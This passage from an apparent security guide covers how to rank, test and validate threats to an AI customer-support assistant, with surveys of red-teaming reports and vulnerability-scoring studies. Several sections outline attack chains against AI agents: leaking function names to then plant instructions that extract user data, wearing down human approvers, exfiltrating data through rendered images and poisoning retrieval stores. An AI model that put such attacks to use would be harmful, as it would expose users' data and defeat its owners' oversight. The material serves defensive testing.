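Ranking by ease × impact score gives the order A, B, C, E, D. The tests for A and B take all 11 days and cover $130,000.

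Ranking by loss per test-day gives the order C, A, E, B, D. The first three tests take 2 + 6 + 3 = 11 days and cover $220,000, or 81% of the total expected loss. If each test averts half the loss it covers, this plan saves $110,000 a year, compared with $65,000 for ranking by the scores and $35,000 for ranking by the pyramid.

The example favors the third method because the cheapest test happens to address the largest loss. The comparison also uses the same loss estimates that the method relies on, so the method's advantage could disappear if those estimates were wrong.

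Taking tests in order of loss per day doesn't always give the best plan either. With 13 days, the team would choose C, A and E again and have two days left, while C, A and B would fill all 13 days and cover $230,000. Five tests have only 32 possible combinations, so the team can compare them all in a spreadsheet.

### Changing an assumption

The least realistic assumption is that every test averts the same share of loss. Suppose the other tests still avert half, but A's averts only 20% because the company can't change the language model. The best two plans are now:

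C, A and E: 0.5 × $130,000 + 0.2 × $90,000 = $83,000

C, B and E: 0.5 × $170,000 = $85,000

B replaces A, even though A's expected loss is more than twice B's. The two plans are equally good if A's test averts about 22% of A's expected loss, so before committing six days to that test, the team should consider what it could fix.

The team can be confident about testing C even if it is quite unsure of C's rank by expected loss. C loses first place if its yearly probability falls below 1.8%, but if every test again averts the same share, C, A and E remain the best choice as long as that probability is above 0.2%. At 0.2%, C's expected loss is $10,000, and the plan covers $130,000, the same as A and B.

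Changing A's test may be a better option. The company could put a refund limit in the payment software and spend one day trying to get around it. The tests for C, A, E and B would then take 2 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 11 days and cover $260,000, which is everything except D. This assumes the shorter test averts the same share of loss as the others, which is reasonable if the limit is low.

### How teams choose in practice

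In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's AI red team (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to start with what could go wrong in a particular product, then work backwards to the attacks that could cause it. The team skips attacks that rely on abilities the model lacks. For example, a small model that can't read encoded text won't follow instructions hidden in it. The team tries simple attacks before elaborate ones because real attackers do the same, and it sees the aim of security as making an attack take more resources than it is worth.

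The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with the attacker's goal. For example, a company worried about someone impersonating its users or agents would first select the tests for that goal, then narrow them down by its business priorities, appetite for risk, industry, legal duties and system design. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating the value of each AI asset and its likelihood of exploitation before an engagement begins. Together, these estimates come close to an expected loss, which a team would still have to weigh against the time each test takes.

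Some teams divide the work by how critical a system is. In Cobalt's survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 47% preferred automated tests for less critical assets and human experts for critical systems and AI applications. The appliance company could apply this within one product by scanning its model file automatically and saving its human testers for the refund tool.

Organisations don't always leave the choice to their testers. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Testing often happened just before release, too late to influence the design. One interviewee worked at a social media company where each of four team members monitored an assigned list of keywords, and the team discussed nothing else. Another said that managers had angrily ordered an end to the attacks because they wanted the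 defenders to win. The sample is small, and the interviews concerned harmful content more than break-ins, but a careful ranking would have made little difference in either workplace.

### Testing only what has a tool

Teams can easily end up choosing tests based on the software they already have. A company that uses a jailbreak generator will learn a lot about its language model's refusals but nothing about who can approve a help article. It may then treat the long list of results as evidence that it has tested the whole system.

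Automated tools can miss problems even in the areas they cover. Yang and colleagues note that many vulnerability databases lack entries for new AI software, and that scanners have trouble with unusual version numbers. For example, llama.cpp labels a release "b7824", which a scanner can't compare with an ordinary number such as 2.3. In Cobalt's survey, 78% of security teams said that purely automated scanners had missed critical problems. Ren and colleagues found that 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but avoided relying on those available.

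AI agents are widening the range of tests that a team can automate. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested an agent system called ARTEMIS in two configurations, costing $18.21 and $59 an hour. The two found similar numbers of vulnerabilities. ARTEMIS produced more false positives than human testers and did worse with graphical interfaces, though models have improved considerably since then and these weaknesses may have shrunk. If agents do more of the attacking, the main limit will be the time people need to check findings and fix problems, so a team should budget for that time too.

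It helps to base the list of tests on the threats before looking for tools. A threat with no suitable tool then stays on the list as untested.

### Testing the model without its surroundings

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises AI red teaming for concentrating on the model's behaviour and neglecting the application around it. Sinha and colleagues reviewed 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. None of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component, while the AI papers left out stages such as scanning and exploiting ordinary software. Real attackers take the easiest way in, whether through an AI component or the ordinary software around it.

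The most serious findings often lie outside the model. In *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (2025), NVIDIA lists its three most significant:

- Applications run code that a language model has written, without isolating it from the rest of the system.
- Retrieval stores have the wrong permissions, so people can read documents they shouldn't see or add text that the model will later read.
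- Chat windows load images or links from the model's output, which can send private data to an attacker's server.

A test that sends prompts to the bare model would miss all three. The application's owner can also fix each one, for example by allowing images only from approved sites.

Old software can also make an AI system vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing application that used an outdated version of the program FFmpeg, which an attacker could exploit to make the server send requests to internal systems. A routine vulnerability assessment could have found the old version, but testing the model's answers would not have.

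### Missing attacks that combine weaknesses

Ranking threats one at a time can hide the danger of an attack that combines several minor weaknesses. In one Microsoft operation, testers discovered the names of internal functions by prompting the model in a language that was rare in its training data. They then planted instructions that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. A team that found only the first weakness might have rated its impact low because it exposed function names, not customer records.

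Later operations followed the same pattern. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on 12 months of red teaming against deployed agents. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on first getting the agent to reveal details of its design, often just by asking. A leak like this mostly embarrasses the owner of a simple chatbot, but with an agent it shows an attacker which tools to target. Testers exploited human approval most consistently, either by wearing reviewers down with repeated requests or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked acceptable. Microsoft warns that testing the model alone won't reveal some of these attack chains.

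Some chains contain no AI-specific attack. Van Tuyl cites the Salesloft Drift incident, in which attackers broke into one environment, stole credentials connected with a chatbot and used them to reach data in other companies' systems.

Threats to the support assistant could also form a chain. D ranks last, with an expected loss of $10,000, but an attacker with a copy of the classifier could practise on it until an email reliably went to a queue where staff rarely check refunds, then send the refund instruction from A. If this raised A's yearly probability from 30% to 50%, it would add 0.2 × $300,000 = $60,000 to the expected loss, six times the expected loss from D alone.

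The team can look for such chains before it has the budget for a red-team engagement. For each low-ranked threat, it can ask which other threats would become easier if this one succeeded, then look for the easiest step to block. Here, the company could stop naming the queue in its automatic replies. That would make the classifier harder to copy and take less time than any of the five tests.

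## Testing whether a ranking can be trusted

The test plans for the support assistant depended on scores and loss estimates that nobody had checked. A team can check whether a ranking separates threats that differ, whether independent raters reproduce it, whether its effort scores match the effort that real attacks take, and whether it matches what happens to deployed systems. A ranking can pass one check and fail the others. For example, raters would agree perfectly on an alphabetical list of threats, but the order would have nothing to do with danger.

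### Whether scores separate threats

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether four existing scoring systems can tell attacks on language models apart. They collected 56 published attacks, eight in each of seven classes, and scored every attack with CVSS and three other systems:

- DREAD rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability out of 10, then averages the five ratings.
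- OWASP Risk Rating combines ratings for likelihood and impact. The study used 15 factors, including the attacker's skill and the financial damage.
- SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) follows a decision tree to an action, such as "immediate" or "scheduled".

Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) supplied the ratings. The researchers reviewed the models' reasoning and averaged the results.

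Mansour Bahar and Wazan measured the spread of the numerical ratings with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. For example, the eight prompt injection attacks got damage ratings of 8, 8, 7, 7, 8, 8, 7 and 7. The average is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the coefficient is 0.5 / 7.5 = 6.7%. The coefficient for damage was below 10% in five of the seven attack classes. Reproducibility ratings varied more, with the coefficient reaching 21% for prompt injection. In CVSS, the attack vector (how the attacker reaches the system) was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, so that rating barely distinguished them. They concluded that the existing systems are inadequate for ranking attacks on language models.

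These coefficients describe the spread within one class, such as the differences between eight kinds of prompt injection. A team that wants to rank prompt injection against poisoning needs to know whether the classes differ from one another, which it can check using the published DREAD scores.

| Class | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreaks | 6.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Black-box jailbreaks | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
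| Prompt injection | 7.1 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Evasion | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Model extraction | 7.0 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Membership inference | 6.8 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 7.2 | 5.8 | 7.8 |

The classes' average DREAD scores differ by less than half a point, while attacks within one class differ by up to 2.4 points, so DREAD gave almost no basis for ranking the classes. SSVC did little better, since it gave the label "immediate" to 40 of the 48 attacks outside the evasion class.

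The conclusion is too strong for CVSS. Each of its ratings has only a few options, but small differences across several ratings can add up. The final scores for poisoning ran from 5.3 (medium) to 9.3 (critical). CVSS did worst on evasion, where the eight attacks differed only in complexity, so five scored 7.5 and three scored 5.9.

The models used as raters may also have caused some of the sameness in the scores. GPT-4o at first gave two jailbreaks identical OWASP ratings, and changed them only when the researchers asked for distinct ones. Llama gave five of the eight poisoning attacks a CVSS score of 10 and the other three 5.7. Averaging then hid large disagreements between the models. For one poisoning attack, their scores were 5.9, 7.7 and 10, and the combined ratings produced a score of 7.5.

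Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method on nine software flaws with official scores, and the models' CVSS ratings exactly matched those scores for seven. But the flaws date from 2014 to 2019, so the models may have seen the scores in training.

*Narratives Mislead* (2026), which examines how language models score bug bounty reports, uses a simple check for arithmetic errors. A CVSS score is calculated from its ratings by a fixed formula, so anyone can recalculate it. Applying this check to the eight black-box jailbreaks in the 56-attack study reveals three mismatches. The CVSS 3.1 formula gives 5.8 for two attacks published as 7.2, and 3.7 for one published as 5.4. Either the scores or the printed ratings are wrong. If the ratings are right, all three attacks drop by one severity level.

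Later evidence is mixed. *SkillVetBench* (2026) scored skills, which are add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. Average CVSS 4.0 scores ran from 1.84 for data exposure to 4.54 for memory poisoning, so CVSS did separate these classes. However, a language model acting as judge rated the data exposure and supply-chain cases as suspicious despite their low CVSS scores. The benchmark's own scale didn't always separate the classes better. On one of its five dimensions, averages for the seven harmful classes ran only from 2.00 to 2.19 out of 3.

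A scoring system's numbers and labels can also rank two threats in opposite orders, so the order in which a team tests them depends on which it sorts by. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) applies CVSS 3.1 and OWASP Risk Rating to threats against language-model systems. Under the OWASP method, one threat scored 33.1 overall and was labeled "medium", while another scored 32.1 and was labeled "high". The second threat had a lower likelihood, but its impact score of 6.8 was in the high band, while the first threat's 5.8 was just below it.

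### Whether raters agree

If two competent people score the same threat differently, its place in the ranking depends partly on who did the scoring. Most of the evidence on such disagreement comes from CVSS and ordinary software.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users, who each scored four common types of problem. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% rated the attack vector "network", the official answer, and 30% rated it "local". There is a case for either answer, because the malicious code arrives over the network but runs on the victim's computer. For a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose "local", the official answer in that case, and 40% chose "network".

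In an example from *Narratives Mislead*, such a disagreement over one rating moves a CVSS score by up to 1.4 points, which can change the severity level. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) reports a larger gap between official sources, with the US National Vulnerability Database giving one flaw 8.8 and the security company Snyk giving it 5.5.

People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Nine months after the survey, 59 of the participants scored the same problems again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. If the 68% includes everyone who changed at least one of four ratings, and the changes were independent, people changed only about one rating in four (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68), which would still be enough to reorder a short list.

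Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose ratings that experts had called difficult, so their results probably overstate the disagreement on an average flaw. But they also cite a 2015 survey by Holm and Afridi in which 38% of evaluations differed in severity from the official ones. Training may not solve the problem, because errors depended more on which rating people were assigning than on their experience or knowledge of the manuals. Still, 80% of the participants considered CVSS useful, including many of the 85% who found it inconsistent.

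The disagreement remains when language models do the scoring. In *From Description to Score* (2025), Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues had five models score more than 31,000 software flaws. Performance varied between models and between the individual CVSS ratings. A company that switches models could therefore see its ranking change even if its threats stay the same.

Aviv and colleagues report the most encouraging result for AI threats. They asked eight independent raters to score threats to the AP2 payment protocol with AIVSS, and the raters matched the reference severity band in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%). But matching a band is easier than matching a score, and the threats may not have varied much. Only 8 of the protocol's 48 threats reached the high band in any deployment. If nearly all the others were medium, a rater who marked every threat medium would match about 83% of the time.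 The raters also applied the same formula, so their agreement doesn't show that the formula puts threats in the right order.

The support assistant's scores are more fragile than that. Threat B is rated high, with an ease score of 3 and an impact score of 4. A rater who scored both one point lower would rate it medium (2 × 3 = 6), and one who scored both one point higher would rate it critical (4 × 5 = 20).

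The company can quickly find out how much its own raters differ. Participants in the CVSS survey said an assessment takes them about five minutes on average. At that speed, four people could each score all five threats in about 25 minutes. They should score the threats separately before discussing them, because a group that agrees on scores in a meeting has no record of how much its members initially disagreed.

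### Agreement with a list already on the table

FRAME, the method that combines feasibility, published success rates and impact, has had the broadest evaluation of the AI-specific methods considered so far. Shapira and colleagues tried it on six real systems, including an email malware filter, a satellite communication system and a model that ranks product photographs. Developers and researchers who worked on each system answered FRAME's questionnaire, and FRAME produced a ranked list of attacks. In all six cases, the same people then agreed that the top attacks were the most serious.

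Three experts in attacks on machine learning also reviewed each list. They rated overall accuracy 10 out of 10 for two systems, 9 for two and 8 for two, an average of 9.

The main weakness is that everyone saw FRAME's answer before giving an opinion. People shown a plausible list can easily find reasons for its order and have trouble noticing what it omits. The experts also discussed each system and filled in one questionnaire together, so the 9 is their joint answer, which doesn't show whether the three would have agreed separately.

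The owners' agreement is partly circular too, because FRAME calculates its ranking from their severity ratings. For example, the email filter's owners had indicated in FRAME that privacy mattered before they agreed that privacy attacks were relevant. Their agreement shows that FRAME reflects its users' priorities, which is useful, but not that the attacks are likely to work.

The experts were willing to give low ratings. For a model that scores how relevant products are to a search, they gave the fifth-ranked attack an average relevance of about 2 out of 10. FRAME had also given that attack a very low score. A better evaluation would have asked the experts to rank the attacks themselves before seeing FRAME's list. It could also have shown some experts the same attacks in a scrambled order. If they had rated the scrambled list 8 out of 10, a 9 for the real list would be only weak evidence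 that FRAME's order was right.

### Comparing effort scores with real attacks

Effort scores should be easier to check than impact scores because researchers can measure hours and dollars, but ratings can be far from those measurements. The 56-attack study's average DREAD exploitability ratings ranged only from 6.8 to 7.6 across the seven classes, while the measured cost of jailbreaking different models varied more than a hundredfold. The raters scored each technique without a particular target, so they could not account for a target's defenses.

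The factors in a score may also be going out of date. *LLM in the Middle* points out that OWASP Risk Rating counts the attacker's skill and CVSS doesn't. The paper suggests that skill may matter less now that attackers can find ready-made exploits and get help from language models, and that the resources an attack needs may be a better guide. A team could test this by recording both the skill and the resources needed for each attack.

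FRAME at least uses measured success rates, which a language model extracted from published papers. When Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8, so some rankings are probably based on wrong figures. Success rates also don't measure effort. An attack that works 90% of the time may take more effort than one that works 5% of the time, if the first needs months of preparation and the second takes a minute per attempt.

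The case studies in MITRE ATLAS are useful for checking what access and tools an attack needed. If several attackers got in through a public chat window, a team that assumed the attack required a stolen login should raise the attack's ease score. But a case study usually describes an attack that worked, often a demonstration by researchers. If one group succeeds in 10 hours and nine others give up after 40 hours each, the published record will probably include only the 10 hours, not the total of 370.

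### Comparing rankings with incidents

Incident databases seem to offer the most direct check, since they record what went wrong with deployed systems. For the largest, the AI Incident Database, Krawczyk and colleagues cite a count of 1,366 distinct incidents as of March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. The AI Vulnerability Database is much smaller, with 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its public site when they reviewed it.

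The AI Incident Database reliably records the date, the system, the organisation that deployed it and the people harmed. Contributors can also add the attacker's intent and the cause of the failure, but most entries leave these out. The standard fields don't include how long the attacker worked, how much they spent or how many attempts failed, so researchers can't use the database to test an effort score. It also doesn't count the systems in use, so they can't calculate an incident rate from it alone.

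Reporting bias is a bigger problem, because some harms are much easier to notice and publicise than others. Suppose that 200 prompt injections and 50 embarrassing false answers occur in a year. These figures are illustrative. If 2% of the injections and 40% of the false answers become public, the database will contain:

Prompt injections: 200 × 0.02 = 4

False answers: 50 × 0.4 = 20

False answers would appear five times as common as injections, even though injections were actually four times as common as false answers. Model extraction and backdoors are probably even harder to see, since the owner may have nothing to report if the copy is good or the trigger is rare.

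Databases of attacks have a different bias. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks in a dataset connected with MITRE ATLAS, of which 53.6% targeted models, 35.2% data and 11.2% deployment. Attackers may still often target the software around a model, where NVIDIA's red team made its most serious findings. The deployment share is more likely low because researchers write papers about attacks on models, while companies record a stolen password or a misconfigured server as an ordinary break-in. Counting ATLAS's own case studies does not show which attacks are common either, because a new kind of attack makes a better case study than another example of an old one.

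Surveys can include incidents that companies never made public. In Cobalt's survey, about one in five respondents reported experiencing a security incident involving a language model in the past year. But respondents can report only the attacks they noticed, so a company with good monitoring may report ten attacks while a company without monitoring reports zero, even if both were attacked equally often. Respondents may also mean different things by "prompt injection", and those who have had an incident may be more willing to answer. To test a ranking, a survey would have to define each class of attack, ask about each one separately, and ask how respondents would have detected it.

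Defence can also make a correct ranking look wrong. If a ranking persuades companies to protect themselves against its top threat, successful attacks of that kind should become rarer. OWASP gives this kind of explanation for prompt injection's low incident count. Counts of attempted attacks would help to show whether a threat was overrated or defences were working, but few databases contain them.

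### What ordinary software shows

Researchers have far more data on the exploitation of ordinary software flaws, and severity scores predict it poorly. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes an analysis of about 132,000 flaws with CVSS scores, which found no clear correlation between severity and the likelihood of exploitation. But FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, says the score measures severity and not risk, so the mistake is often in how companies use it.

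*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) looked at 13 flaws that attackers had exploited and found that 12 had CVSS scores above 7. It argues that all 13 should have scored above 9 because attackers were using them, but CVSS isn't meant to record exploitation. The 12 high scores also prove little, because a system that rated every flaw 8 would have scored all 13 above 7. Both this paper and *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* describe a comparison of 600 Microsoft flaws in which CVSS and two other systems put too many flaws in their high-priority categories.

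The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited, but its scores can come too late. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* found that 275 exploited flaws, or 22.4% of those it studied, had no EPSS score before the exploitation became known. The team should test its ranking of AI threats the same way, by comparing incidents with the scores it had beforehand, because anyone can give a high score to an attack that is already in the news.

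### When overall agreement hides a serious error

Even with good data, a team can choose a measure that makes its ranking look better than it is. A common choice is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The support assistant's threats rank differently by ease × impact than by expected yearly loss.

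| Threat | Rank by product | Rank by expected loss | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

For five threats, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (5 × (5² − 1)):

1 − 6 × 6 / 120 = 0.7

The rankings have different threats at the top, even though their correlation is 0.7. If the company could address only two threats, it would choose A and B if it ranked them by the product, and their expected losses total $130,000. If it ranked them by expected loss, it would choose C and A, which total $190,000.

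A third ranking, C, A, E, D, B, also has a correlation of 0.7 with the order by expected loss. Its mistakes are all in the last three places, so a team using it would still start with C and A. Spearman's correlation gives the same weight to equal mistakes at the top and bottom of the list, even though a team with limited time seldom reaches the bottom.

Five threats are also too few for the correlation to prove much. Of their 120 possible orders, 14 have a correlation of at least 0.7 with any given order, so a random ranking would do this well about 12% of the time. A more useful measure is how much of the expected loss a team would cover by addressing the top two or three threats. The top two threats when ranked by the product cover an expected loss of 130, which is 68% of the 190 covered by the best possible pair. This measure still depends on the loss estimates, so a real test needs evidence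 from outside the ranking.

### A fair test of a pyramid

A fair test would start with several people independently ranking the threats to each system from the same description, some using the pyramid and others only their own judgment. They would submit their rankings before any attacks began, so nobody could adjust them to fit the results. A random order would provide a further comparison. If the pyramid did no better than unaided judgment, it would have added nothing as a ranking, even if its order was roughly right.

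Independent red teams would then attack the systems without seeing the rankings. The organisers would give every team the same starting access and a definition of success, such as getting the assistant to pay a refund that nobody approved. The teams would record working hours, skills, tools and spending. They would attempt the threats in random order, since people get to know a system as they work on it.

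Failed attempts have to stay in the results. Suppose three teams attempt the same attack with a limit of 40 hours. One succeeds after 5 hours, one succeeds after 12, and one fails. Leaving out the failure gives an average of 8.5 hours, which makes the attack look easy. Recording it as "more than 40" gives a median of 12 hours and keeps the evidence that one team failed.

A separate panel should judge impact from what the attackers achieved, without knowing the ranking or how many hours each attack took. A panel that knew an attack took 35 hours might assume it was serious.

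For the AI Security Pyramid of Pain, which ranks countermeasures, the teams should also attack each system with and without each layer's defence. If an attack takes 6 hours without an input filter and 20 hours with it, the filter adds 14 hours. If the pyramid's ranking is right, the added time should rise from the base to the top. The organisers should spend the same amount on each defence, or the results may only reflect differences in budget. Different teams should attack the two versions, because a team that has beaten the undefended one already knows the route.

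Such a test would be expensive but possible. Six layers, four systems, two versions and three teams for each make 6 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 144 attempts. If every attempt reached the 40-hour limit, the test would take 5,760 hours, or roughly three years of work for one person. AI agents could do some of it much more cheaply. At the $168 median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's network break-ins, 144 runs would cost about $24,000. The test would still need human teams, because some attacks involve deceiving staff or gaining a supplier's trust, and an attack that is easy for an agent may be hard for a person.

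Neither AI pyramid came with a test like this. Bouwman and colleagues' study came closer, but it covered only the lower levels of Bianco's original pyramid. Someone may have tested an AI pyramid since, perhaps a company that didn't publish the results, but a team shouldn't assume so without seeing the recorded hours and the failures.

The appliance company can run a small version during the tests it already plans. Two people who won't do the testing can write down how many hours they expect each attack to take, and the testers can record the actual hours without seeing the estimates. This would work for A, B and D, but not for E, which has no attacker. The company can't attack C's supplier without permission, but it could time an attempt to plant an altered model file on a copy of its own system. If a false help article gets through in two hours when the estimate was a month, the company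 needs to change B's ease score before the next round of testing.
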